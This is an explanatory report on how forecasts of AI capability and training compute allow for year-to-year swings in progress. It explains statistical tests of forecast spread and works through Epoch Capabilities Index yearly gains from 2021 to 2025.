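# Do forecasts of AI capability and computing power allow for year-to-year swings in progress?

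## What would it mean for a forecast to reproduce year-to-year variability?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate how capable AI models will be at future dates, or how much computing power developers will use to train them. Forecasters usually give a central path, often a past trend continued for some years, and a range around it. Actual progress varies more from year to year than a trend line does, and a forecast can allow for those swings or leave them out.

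A forecast of average growth can be right over several years and wrong in each one, which matters to anyone who plans one year at a time. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an index of capability will grow 11 points a year, and it grows 5, 17, 6 and 16 points over the next four years. The total is 44, so the forecast average was right. But a team that built safety tests at the start of the second year to be hard enough for 11 more points of progress would have found them too easy, because the index rose 17 points that year.

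### The measures and their units

Most measurement of AI capability starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored from 0% to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Benchmarks also fail to separate models that are too weak to answer any of the questions. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT.

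Ho and colleagues therefore put many benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so one statistical fit can estimate all the C, D and α values. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's value can shift slightly when new results are added.

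Time horizon measures AI capability in hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI evaluation group METR updates from time to time, describes the method. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of a large set of software tasks, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. That number describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

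Training compute is an input to progress: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

Time horizon and training compute have grown multiplicatively, so analysts measure their growth in logarithms. If a time horizon rises from 1 hour to 2 in one year and from 8 hours to 16 in a later one, it doubles both times, but the second gain is eight times as large in hours. The latest years would therefore dominate any measure of variability in raw hours, even if the pace of doubling never changed. Logarithms turn steady exponential growth into a straight line. They also give equal size to a loss and the gain that reverses it. Duke University's *The logarithm transformation* gives the example of a 50% fall, which is a change of −0.693 in natural logarithms, and the 100% rise that reverses it, which is +0.693. The ECI needs no conversion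 because its points already behave roughly like logarithms of time horizon. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling.

The yearly gain is the change over one year in the logarithm of time horizon or compute, or in points on the ECI. For the capability measures, forecasters usually predict the frontier, which is the best result any model has achieved up to a given date. A path is one series of values that a measure takes over successive years, whether observed or simulated.

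### Spread, bias and underdispersion

A full forecast is a forecast distribution, which the textbook chapter *The statistical forecasting perspective* defines as the set of values the future quantity could take, along with their relative probabilities. A single predicted number only summarizes this distribution. Spread is the distribution's width, which forecasters give as a standard deviation or an interval. Bias is a tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low on average, regardless of spread.

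A forecast is underdispersed when its spread is too small for the errors that actually occur. The term is common in weather forecasting, where a forecast is often an ensemble, or collection of simulated outcomes. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a weather model that produces such ensembles, divides the spread by the typical size of the error. A ratio below 1 suggests underdispersion, or overconfidence. *SimCast-S2S* (2026), on rainfall forecasts, describes the same fault as narrow probability distributions that give too little weight to outcomes in the tails.

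Bias can make a forecast look underdispersed because, as Dirkson and Buehner (2025) note in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, a forecast's average error inflates its total error relative to its spread. For example, a forecast might have a spread of 4 and outcomes that scatter with a standard deviation of 4, but around a centre 6 points higher than predicted. The typical error is then √(4² + 6²), about 7.2, and the ratio of spread to error is 0.55. Somebody who looked only at the ratio would widen the range, but the actual fault is that the centre is too low. A few years of faster growth than expected will produce this pattern in AI forecasts.

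### Four sources of uncertainty

Uncertainty about a future value has at least four sources, and they behave differently as the forecast reaches further ahead.

- **The average growth rate.** Forecasters estimate it from a short record, and any error in it repeats every year. An estimate 2 points a year too low is 8 points too low after four years.
- **Process variability.** The pace of progress really does vary, with good years and bad years around whatever the average is. Good and bad years partly cancel over time.
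- **Measurement error.** A benchmark result or a compute estimate can be off even when nothing about the underlying progress is unusual. METR warns, for example, that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.
- **The choice of model.** A straight line through the logarithms and a curve that bends upward may fit the past about equally well and then diverge. METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one, which is evidence about those years only.

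Statistical texts often group measurement error with natural variability. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), for example, splits an observation into a predictable signal and noise, and counts both as noise. A study of year-to-year swings has to separate them, because measurement error makes progress look more variable than it is. Suppose true yearly gains have a standard deviation of 4 and each reading of the index has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. A measured yearly gain is the difference between two readings, so it includes both errors, and the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(16 + 4 + 4), or about 4.9. Measurement error also leaves a recognizable pattern, because a reading that is too high raises that year's measured gain and lowers the next year's.

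Model choice is the source of uncertainty that forecasters most often leave out, and it can be the largest. Chatfield describes an exercise by the statistician David Draper with ten economic models of the oil price, all using data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Uncertainty about the future under the chosen model, which is normally the only part an analyst counts, made up only about 20% of the overall variance. Such omissions make intervals too narrow even in routine work. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman reports that for one common class of models, nominal 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of later outcomes. Hyndman also notes that the process behind the data may not continue as before, a danger that no amount of past data removes. Ho and colleagues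 found a mild case of this in AI, where a trend line fitted in September 2024 ran slightly low over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived.

### An interval for the trend and an interval for next year

Published ranges for AI growth are easy to misread because a "95%" range can be either of two kinds of interval. A confidence interval for a trend is a range for the average growth rate, so it leaves out the scatter of individual years. A prediction interval, in Chatfield's usage, is a range for a future value, which is still random at the time of the forecast.

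Suppose nine past yearly gains average 11 points, and independent yearly gains are known to vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the average is 4/√9, or 1.3, so the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 8.4 to 13.6. A prediction for the tenth year must account for both the error in the average and the variation in a single year's gain. Its standard deviation is √(1.3² + 4²), or 4.2, so the 95% prediction interval runs from about 2.7 to 19.3, more than three times as wide as the confidence interval. With a hundred years of data, the confidence interval would extend less than a point either side of the average, but the prediction interval would still extend almost 8 points each way.

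Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The interval describes uncertainty about the slope of the trend line, not the range of possible gains next year, so a gain of 0.3 or 0.9 in a single year would not contradict the estimate.

### Two ensembles with the same first year

Even a proper prediction interval describes only one date at a time. The changes between dates depend on how the forecaster simulates the years, as two invented ensembles illustrate. Each consists of many simulated paths on an index and uses a normal distribution with a mean of 11 points and a standard deviation of 4.

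In ensemble A, each path draws a yearly gain once and keeps it, so one path might gain 7 points every year and another 15. In ensemble B, each path draws a new gain every year, so a single path might gain 7, then 15, then 12, then 9. After t years, the total gain in A is t times one draw, so its standard deviation is 4t. The total in B is the sum of t independent draws, whose highs and lows partly cancel, so its standard deviation is 4√t.

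| Years ahead | Mean total gain | Spread in A | Spread in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 33 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 44 | 16 | 8 |

Ensembles A and B have the same distribution of outcomes after one year. Each path in A gains the same amount every year, though that amount differs between paths. A therefore has no year-to-year variability, even though its spread after four years is twice that of B and makes it look like the more cautious forecast. The chance that at least one of the four years brings a gain below 5 points is 7% in A, where all four years would then be below 5, and 24% in B. After a first-year gain of 5 points, someone using A would be certain of another 5 the next year, while someone using B would still expect 11.

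Forecasts made of smooth paths can have a wide range or a narrow one, as work on population forecasting shows. *Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts* (Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li, 2004) compared two methods. One drew a growth rate for a target year and moved each path smoothly towards it, much as in A. The other, closer to B, let the growth rate fluctuate from year to year, with part of each year's deviation carrying over to the next. When the growth rate had the same long-run mean and variance in both methods, the variance of the smooth forecasts grew with the square of time, while that of the irregular forecasts grew in proportion to time over long spans, so the smooth forecasts eventually had the wider range. In a fuller example for the United States, however, the irregular forecasts had the wider ranges, because the historical record implied much more variable fertility than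 the official high and low scenarios did.

A realistic AI forecast needs both uncertainty about the average growth rate, as in ensemble A, and process variability, as in ensemble B. If these are independent and have standard deviations a and b, respectively, the variance of the total gain after t years is a²t² + b²t. With a = 2 and b = 3.5, the standard deviation of the total gain is again about 4 after one year, and 10.6 after four. Readers cannot tell from the first-year range alone which mixture the forecaster had in mind.

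Ranges for every year do not show whether a forecast reproduces year-to-year variability either. A third ensemble, C, could draw each year's gain independently, with standard deviations of 4, 6.9, 8.9 and 10.6 in the four successive years. Its total gain would have the same mean and spread as A's at every date, so a chart of the ranges would be identical, although the paths in C swing from year to year and those in A never do. (The example uses normal draws for simplicity. They sometimes give a negative gain, most often in C, although a frontier cannot fall.) Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove more generally that infinitely many sets of paths share the same distributions at each date but give different probabilities for events that depend on more than one date.

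The central line doesn't show how uneven the paths are either. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that a line through the means or medians looks smoother than any real path, because averaging removes the swings. The median of B rises by a steady 11 points a year, though hardly any path in B does. So a smooth central forecast isn't evidence that the forecaster ignored uneven years, and checking for that requires looking at the simulated paths themselves.

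A forecast can get the range at a date right and the variability along a path wrong, or the reverse. *PathFM* (2026), which covers the generation of whole forecast paths, therefore scores the two separately. It tests the total, the maximum and the date of first crossing a threshold, alongside the usual scores for single dates. Forecasts of AI progress need one test that counts how often outcomes fall inside the stated ranges, and another that compares how much yearly gains vary along the forecast paths with how much they vary in the measured record.

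## How can forecast spread be tested against what happened?

In the earlier example, a capability index gained 5, 17, 6 and 16 points in four years. If the forecast for each year had been a normal distribution with a mean of 11 points and a standard deviation of 4, every gain would have missed the mean by 5 or 6 points. Statisticians and weather forecasters have developed several tests of whether misses of that size fit the stated spread.

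### Interval coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. For N outcomes y, each with an interval from l to u,

coverage = (number of outcomes with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N.

About 80% of outcomes should fall inside a forecast's 80% intervals. In the example, the 80% interval runs from 5.9 to 16.1 (11 ± 1.28 × 4). The gains of 6 and 16 are just inside it, and those of 5 and 17 are outside, so coverage is 50%. Coverage can be low because the intervals are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. Counting the misses on each side helps to separate the two. Here one outcome fell below the interval and one above, which suggests that the interval is too narrow.

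*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) applied this test to 11 AI language models. The models gave 90% intervals for the answers to 1,000 numerical questions about news events, such as the size of the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1% coverage, and the worst reached 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, chance alone would rarely move a calibrated forecaster's coverage more than 2 points from 90%, so the intervals were clearly too narrow. Overall coverage can also hide differences between kinds of question. Most of the models had coverage above 80% when the true answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was above 100,000.

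Coverage has an obvious loophole, which is that a forecaster can reach 100% by giving enormous ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use the Winkler interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

α is the probability that the interval leaves out, so it is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Lower scores are better, and each point by which an outcome misses an 80% interval adds as much to the score as 10 extra points of width. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms before computing the score, so that questions with very large answers don't dominate the average.

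### The probability integral transform and the rank histogram

Coverage counts a gain of 6 points, which is barely inside the interval, the same as a gain of 11 in the middle of it. The probability integral transform (PIT) keeps that information. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution, meaning that F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, the PIT value of an outcome x is

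p = F(x).

An outcome at the forecast median has a PIT value of 0.5. If the forecaster gave a 5% chance to a higher outcome, the value is 0.95. The gains of 5, 17, 6 and 16 have PIT values of 0.07, 0.93, 0.11 and 0.89.

If every forecast distribution is right, PIT values are uniform, so in the long run a tenth of them fall in each tenth of the scale and their histogram is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe how to interpret other shapes. The histogram is U-shaped when forecast ranges are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails, and has a hump in the middle when they are too wide. Bias makes the histogram slope, with values piling up towards 1 if progress keeps beating the forecasts. Of the four values in the example, two lie near 0 and two near 1, as they would if the spread were too small and there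 were no bias. The histogram also shows coverage, which for the central 80% interval is the share of PIT values between 0.1 and 0.9.

The rank histogram does the same job when the forecast is an ensemble. The analyst sorts the simulated outcomes from lowest to highest and finds where the real outcome falls among them. With nine simulated gains, there are ten possible positions, each with a 10% chance if the real gain behaves like one more draw from the ensemble. The analyst repeats this for many forecasts and plots how often each position occurs. The shapes have the same meanings as before.

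Those readings can be wrong. According to Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), a U shape can also come from conditional bias, where forecasts are too high in some circumstances and too low in others. For example, an AI forecaster who always expected too little progress in years with a new training method, and too much in other years, would produce a U shape. Errors in the observations can also distort the histogram.

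A flat PIT histogram also doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and forecast the outcome's exact distribution. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run record and always forecast a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. A third forecaster, modelled on an example of Hamill's, was wrong in every round. Its forecast was half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or correctly centred but too wide, each with probability one third. All three had essentially flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes.

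The ideal forecaster's distributions were sharper, meaning more concentrated, than the climatological forecaster's. Its 90% intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, compared with 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, meaning that they agree statistically with outcomes. Someone who gave the same wide range for AI progress every year could be calibrated in this sense without anticipating which years would be fast.

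Histograms also need a lot of data. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, asked more than 15 statisticians to judge by eye whether histograms came from uniform data, and used their answers to calculate how often such judgements are wrong. With 60 outcomes, a histogram of more than six bars would lead people to reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster over a third of the time. Yearly AI forecasts have produced far fewer than 60 outcomes for any one measure. For small samples, Gneiting and colleagues find it adequate to plot the cumulative share of PIT values against the diagonal line that uniform values would follow.

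### The ratio of spread to error

For an ensemble of M members, the full formula for the ratio of spread to error in *GenCast* is

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × √(average ensemble variance) / √(average squared error of the ensemble mean).

The first factor corrects for the imprecision of a small ensemble's mean. It is 1.05 for ten members and practically 1 for a thousand. In the example, the squared errors are 36, 36, 25 and 25. They average 30.5, and the square root of that is 5.52, so the ratio is 4/5.52, or 0.72. The errors themselves average zero, so bias does not explain why the ratio is below 1.

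*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a paper on river-flow forecasts, requires analysts to average the variances and then take the square root when spreads differ between forecasts. For two forecasts with standard deviations of 2 and 6, this gives about 4.5. Averaging the standard deviations gives 4, which makes the forecasts look narrower than they were. The paper also subtracts the average error before measuring the scatter of the errors, and reports that average separately, so that bias doesn't count as a fault in the spread.

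When the forecast is of the true value, Dirkson and Buehner subtract the variance of the measurement error from the average squared error. If each reading of the index again has an error with a standard deviation of 2, the variance to subtract for a yearly gain is 8. Subtracting it lowers the typical error in the example from 5.5 to 4.7 and raises the ratio from 0.72 to 0.84.

People who forecast AI progress often publish a few percentiles and no ensemble. For such forecasts, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) calculates the mean and variance from the quantile function, which gives the forecast value at each probability level. An analyst who has only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles must assume the shape of the distribution between them and in the tails, and the resulting mean and variance depend on that assumption.

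Dirkson and Buehner prove that the spread can equal the typical error, giving a ratio of exactly 1, even when the forecasts have the wrong variance over time. For example, a forecaster might issue a new ensemble each year and move its centre up or down in anticipation of a fast or slow year. Suppose real yearly gains have a standard deviation of 4 points across the years, while the gains forecast by the ensemble members have one of 6. If the members have a correlation of 0.61 with one another and 0.5 with the outcome, the average spread within a year and the typical error are both 3.7 points. The ratio is then 1, although the forecast gains vary 50% more than the real ones. Dirkson and Buehner recommend comparing the average, the variance over time and the correlations separately.

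### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution with one number. It measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution F and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

Gneiting and colleagues give an equivalent form that is easier to compute from simulations:

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

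where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast draws and the outcome. On its own, it would encourage forecasters to give only their median and no range at all. The second term corrects this by giving credit for spread. The CRPS is in the units of the forecast, lower is better, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. It is also a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they really believe.

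The table below applies three of the tests to the gains of 5, 17, 6 and 16, using normally distributed forecasts that all have a mean of 11.

| Forecast standard deviation | Outcomes inside the 80% interval | Spread divided by error | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.36 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 4 of 4 | 1.09 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 4 of 4 | 2.17 | 3.8 |

Coverage is the same for standard deviations of 6 and 12, but the CRPS is worse for the wider forecast. The CRPS also separated the forecasters in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, where the ideal forecaster averaged 0.56 and the climatological one 0.78. But the score combines errors in centre and spread, so a forecaster with a good central estimate and a range that is much too narrow can beat one with a poor central estimate and a realistic range. This makes the CRPS better for ranking forecasts than for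 finding what is wrong with them.

### A predictive check on yearly gains

The tests above use only the distribution at each date. Testing year-to-year variability requires a statistic that depends on several years at once. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, set out the general method. An analyst simulates many datasets from a model, calculates some statistic T for each, and finds where the value of T for the real data falls among them. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan, lists standard deviations among the features that such a check can examine. For AI forecasts, the steps would be:

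1. Simulate several thousand paths from the forecast, each covering the same years as the observed record.
2. Within each path, calculate the yearly gains g and their standard deviation, s = √(Σ(g − ḡ)²/(n − 1)), where ḡ is that path's average gain and n the number of gains.
3. Calculate s for the observed gains, and find the share of simulated paths with an s at least as large.

The forecast paths are too smooth if the share is close to zero and too erratic if it is close to 100%. The test subtracts each path's own average, so a forecast of average growth that is too high or too low does not affect the result. Climate scientists also separate errors in variability from other errors. In *Exploiting large ensembles for a better yet simpler climate model evaluation*, Suarez-Gutierrez, Milinski and Maher (2021) used large ensembles from ten climate models to attribute mismatches with observed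 temperatures either to the models' internal variability or to their response to outside influences.

The gains of 5, 17, 6 and 16 have an s of 6.4. The three invented ensembles from the previous section give very different results against it:

- **Ensemble A**, in which each path repeats one gain every year, has an s of 0 in every path. It fails completely, however wide its range.
- **Ensemble B**, with an independent gain each year and a standard deviation of 4, has an s between 1.4 and 6.5 in 90% of paths. About 5% of its paths are as uneven as the observed record, so it is a borderline case.
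- **Ensemble C**, which has the same range as A at every date, has a typical s of about 8, so the observed value is unremarkable.

The analyst must process the simulated paths in the same way as the real data. If the record is a frontier, each simulated path must also keep only its best result so far. If the record contains measurement error, the analyst should add errors of the same size to the simulated readings before calculating s. Gelman and colleagues also advise plotting the simulated values with the observed one marked, which is more informative than the share alone. For some purposes, a statistic other than s may work better, such as the largest gain in any year or the number of years with a gain below 5 points.

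Testing a model's spread on the years used to fit it is too easy, because those years have already determined the model's variance. A hindcast instead fits the model to earlier years and tests its forecasts against later ones. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran hindcasts on cost data for 51 products and technologies. They estimated their model from five yearly changes at a time, forecast the later years in the data, then moved the window along and repeated this. Successive windows share most of their data, so the errors for one technology are not independent. To account for this, they simulated many datasets of the same size and structure and ran the whole procedure on each, which shows how much any test statistic would vary by chance if the model were right. The same approach would work for short AI records.

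Passing the check can mean very little. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that a pass shows only that the observed statistic would be unsurprising if the model were true, and that its value as evidence depends on how easily a false model would pass. With only four yearly gains to check against, many false models would pass. Suppose an analyst rejects a forecast when fewer than 5% of its paths are at least as uneven as the record. If the forecast has independent normal gains with a standard deviation of 4, but the true standard deviation is 8, the analyst will reject it only 58% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 5.3, the analyst will reject it 22% of the time.

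### How little a few outcomes can prove

Coverage has the same weakness in small samples. If a calibrated forecaster gives five independent 80% intervals, there is about a 26% chance that three or fewer will contain the outcome, and about a 6% chance that two or fewer will. So coverage of 60% (three out of five) is no reason to doubt the forecaster, and coverage of 40% is only moderate evidence of a problem.

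Good results on five forecasts are also weak evidence of calibration. A forecaster with calibrated 80% intervals gets five hits out of five only about a third of the time, while one whose "80%" intervals contain half of all outcomes gets at least four out of five 19% of the time. Distinguishing true coverage of 80% from 60% takes roughly 30 independent outcomes, if the analyst accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the problem. Distinguishing 80% from 70% at the same risks takes more than 100.

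Estimates of variability are also imprecise. If n independent gains come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and s is their sample standard deviation, then (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With four gains, this quantity lies between 0.216 and 9.35 with 95% probability, which gives a 95% interval for σ of about 0.57 to 3.7 times s. In the example, s is 6.4, so the interval runs from 3.6 to 24. It includes the forecaster's value of 4, so these four years don't prove that the forecast was underdispersed.

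The interval narrows slowly as the number of gains increases. With ten gains it runs from 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with thirty from 0.80 to 1.3 times. These figures assume that the gains are normally distributed. If progress has occasional extreme years, a short record may contain none of them, and the estimate can then be much too low.

Quarterly or monthly data would give more gains to work with, but the amount of information would not increase in proportion. One slow quarter may often follow another, in which case the quarterly gains are not independent. Shorter periods also contain less real progress, so the same measurement error is larger relative to each gain.

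### Outcomes that move together

The calculations above require independent outcomes, and there can be far fewer of those than forecasts. If 200 people each give an 80% interval for the same benchmark's score at the end of the year, there are 200 intervals but only one outcome. A surprisingly strong model could put that score above most of the intervals at once. This would be some evidence of how well those people judged that year, but very little evidence of how often their intervals contain the truth in general.

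Different questions can also depend on the same event, as when one new model raises the best score on several benchmarks within a week. In the extreme case, five 80% intervals either all contain their outcomes or all miss. A calibrated forecaster then has a 20% chance of missing all five, compared with 0.03% if the outcomes are independent. Someone who treated those five misses as separate failures would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was badly calibrated.

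Real benchmarks are somewhere between these extremes, though there is good evidence that they overlap heavily. Epoch AI compared models' scores across pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.68 for pairs in the same category and 0.79 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component, interpreted as general capability, accounted for about half of the variance in the benchmark scores behind the ECI.

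Those are correlations between scores across models, and the correlations between forecast errors could be lower or higher. Part of the overlap exists because newer models with more training compute do better on everything, which forecasters can anticipate. But even moderate correlation between errors makes extra benchmarks much less informative. When n errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. Ten benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones by this measure, and adding more benchmarks could never raise that above 1.43.

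Forecasts that look several years ahead also overlap in time. If a forecaster publishes a three-year forecast every January, consecutive forecasts share two years of outcomes, and one exceptional year affects three forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues note that even when forecasts made k steps ahead are ideal, PIT values up to k − 1 steps apart can depend on one another.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how shared causes distort comparisons between forecasters. Many questions about 2024 depended on who would win the US presidential election. A forecaster who gave honest probabilities would average over both results, and would score worse on all of those questions than one who bet confidently on the right winner. The top forecasters for one period may therefore include some who were lucky and overconfident. The paper recommends several separate test periods,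 each with its own forecasting date and outcomes. For AI progress, that means counting each separate year or period as one piece of evidence, however many people and benchmarks it includes.

### Forecasts of one-off events

Many of the best-known AI forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not yet happened, so no forecaster has a record of accuracy in predicting it. These forecasts cannot yet be compared with an outcome, although any forecast whose whole range lies in the past has already failed.

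The arrival of AGI would provide only one PIT value for each forecaster, which would be compatible with almost any spread. If AGI arrived at the 95th percentile of a forecaster's distribution, the forecaster might have been overconfident, or might have been calibrated and seen a 1-in-20 event. The forecasters' PIT values would also not be independent, because they would all depend on the same outcome. Forecasters who define AGI differently might not even agree on the date it arrived.

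Scoring forecasts of yearly benchmark results or training compute can show over time whether a person's ranges are generally too narrow. These scores are only indirect evidence about AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term questions with precise answers but poorly calibrated on vague, distant ones.

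## How much has measured AI capability varied from year to year?

The record of yearly gains in AI capability is short for testing yearly forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives yearly gains for four full years. METR's time horizons give them for six, although the early METR gains depend on only three models. Progress was uneven on both measures, but the fast years differ between them, and moving the end of the year by a few weeks can change how the years rank.

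### Yearly gains on the ECI

The standard version of the index leaves out models from before 2023 because few of them have scores on enough benchmarks. For a study of longer trends, Epoch AI relaxed that rule and published scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The table shows the best score of any model that was public or announced by 31 December of each year.

| Year | Best model at year-end | ECI | Epoch AI's interval | Gain over the year |
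|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GLaM (Google) | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 | – |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | 11.7 |

Epoch AI published the scores and intervals but not the yearly gains, which this report calculated by subtracting scores. The gains average 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0, about a third of the average. The largest yearly gain was 2.3 times the smallest.

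With only four gains, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, calculated as in the earlier example, runs from about 2.2 to 15 points. This record is therefore consistent with a forecast that assumes a standard deviation of 3 points and with one that assumes 8.

The gains are uneven partly because the frontier rises only when a company releases a better model. GPT-4, released on 14 March, accounted for all of the gain in 2023. No model in the data beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, which scored only 0.8 points higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of the index as a record. By contrast, six releases raised the frontier in 2024 and another six in 2025.

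These steps are real variation for anyone who plans around public models, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of research inside the companies, which may have been steadier than the release dates suggest.

### Moving the end of the year

OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. It raised the frontier by 5.9 points, more than a third of that year's gain. If years ended on 1 December, o1 would count towards 2025, and 2025 would become the fastest year. The next table repeats the calculation for several year-end dates. It starts with the 2023 gain because the data begin in mid-December 2021, too late to give a 2022 gain for most of these dates.

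| Year ends on | Gain to 2023 | Gain to 2024 | Gain to 2025 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 7.2 | 0.8 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| 30 June | 7.2 | 6.5 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| 30 September | 7.2 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 December | 7.2 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| 31 December | 7.2 | 16.5 | 11.7 | 4.6 |

The largest standard deviation is more than double the smallest, even though every row uses the same scores and release dates. The gain to 2023 stays the same because only GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 changed the frontier by more than a point in the two years before Claude 3 Opus.

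The last row is the most relevant for a planner with an annual budget, who cares about calendar years. But 31 December has no special significance for AI development, so an estimate of variability based on that date alone depends partly on an arbitrary choice. Calculating the 12-month gain at the end of every month shows how much the choice of date can matter. The gain was 0.8 points in March 2024 and 19.5 in April 2025. These 12-month periods overlap heavily, so they add few independent observations.

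Gains measured over longer periods depend less on the choice of year-end. The combined gain for 2024 and 2025 is 28.2 points whether the year ends on 1 December or 31 December. A comparison of a forecast with this record should apply the same year-end to the simulated paths, and preferably try several. The simulated paths also need steps of a realistic size, because the yearly gains of a path that rises a little every day would hardly change with the year-end.

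### Errors in the early scores

The intervals in the first table are very wide for the early models. GLaM's interval spans 27 points, almost three times the gain in 2022. Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023 because they depend on few benchmark results. Models from that period needed only three scores to be included in the study, although every model that set a record had at least four.

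Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, anchor the scale. These two have no stated uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The best models of 2021 to 2023 all lie below both anchors, some of them far below.

Independent errors make yearly gains look more variable than they are, as the earlier example with an error of 2 points showed. A simple correction would subtract the error variance from the observed variance, but the published intervals here imply errors too large for that. If they are 90% intervals for independent, normally distributed errors, the errors alone would give the four gains a typical standard deviation of about 7.7 points, nearly twice the observed 4.0. The subtraction would therefore give a negative estimate of the real variance.

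With only four gains, chance could produce this result, but the errors are probably not independent either. If Epoch AI's joint fit places an old benchmark too low on the scale, it can lower the scores of GLaM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together and barely change the gains between them. Shared errors like this largely cancel in a yearly gain, but other errors inflate the swings. The published intervals do not show how large each kind of error is.

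Using the best score to measure the frontier creates another error, because a model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to set a record. That score then remains the frontier until a later model beats it. The error is larger when several top models have similar scores, as they did at the end of 2025.

### The revised index and 2026

Epoch AI has since replaced its older statistical method, which its *Domain-specific ECI* calls frequentist, with a Bayesian model that estimates a probability distribution for each AI model's capability. It published a set of scores as of 1 September 2026, again excluding models from before 2023.

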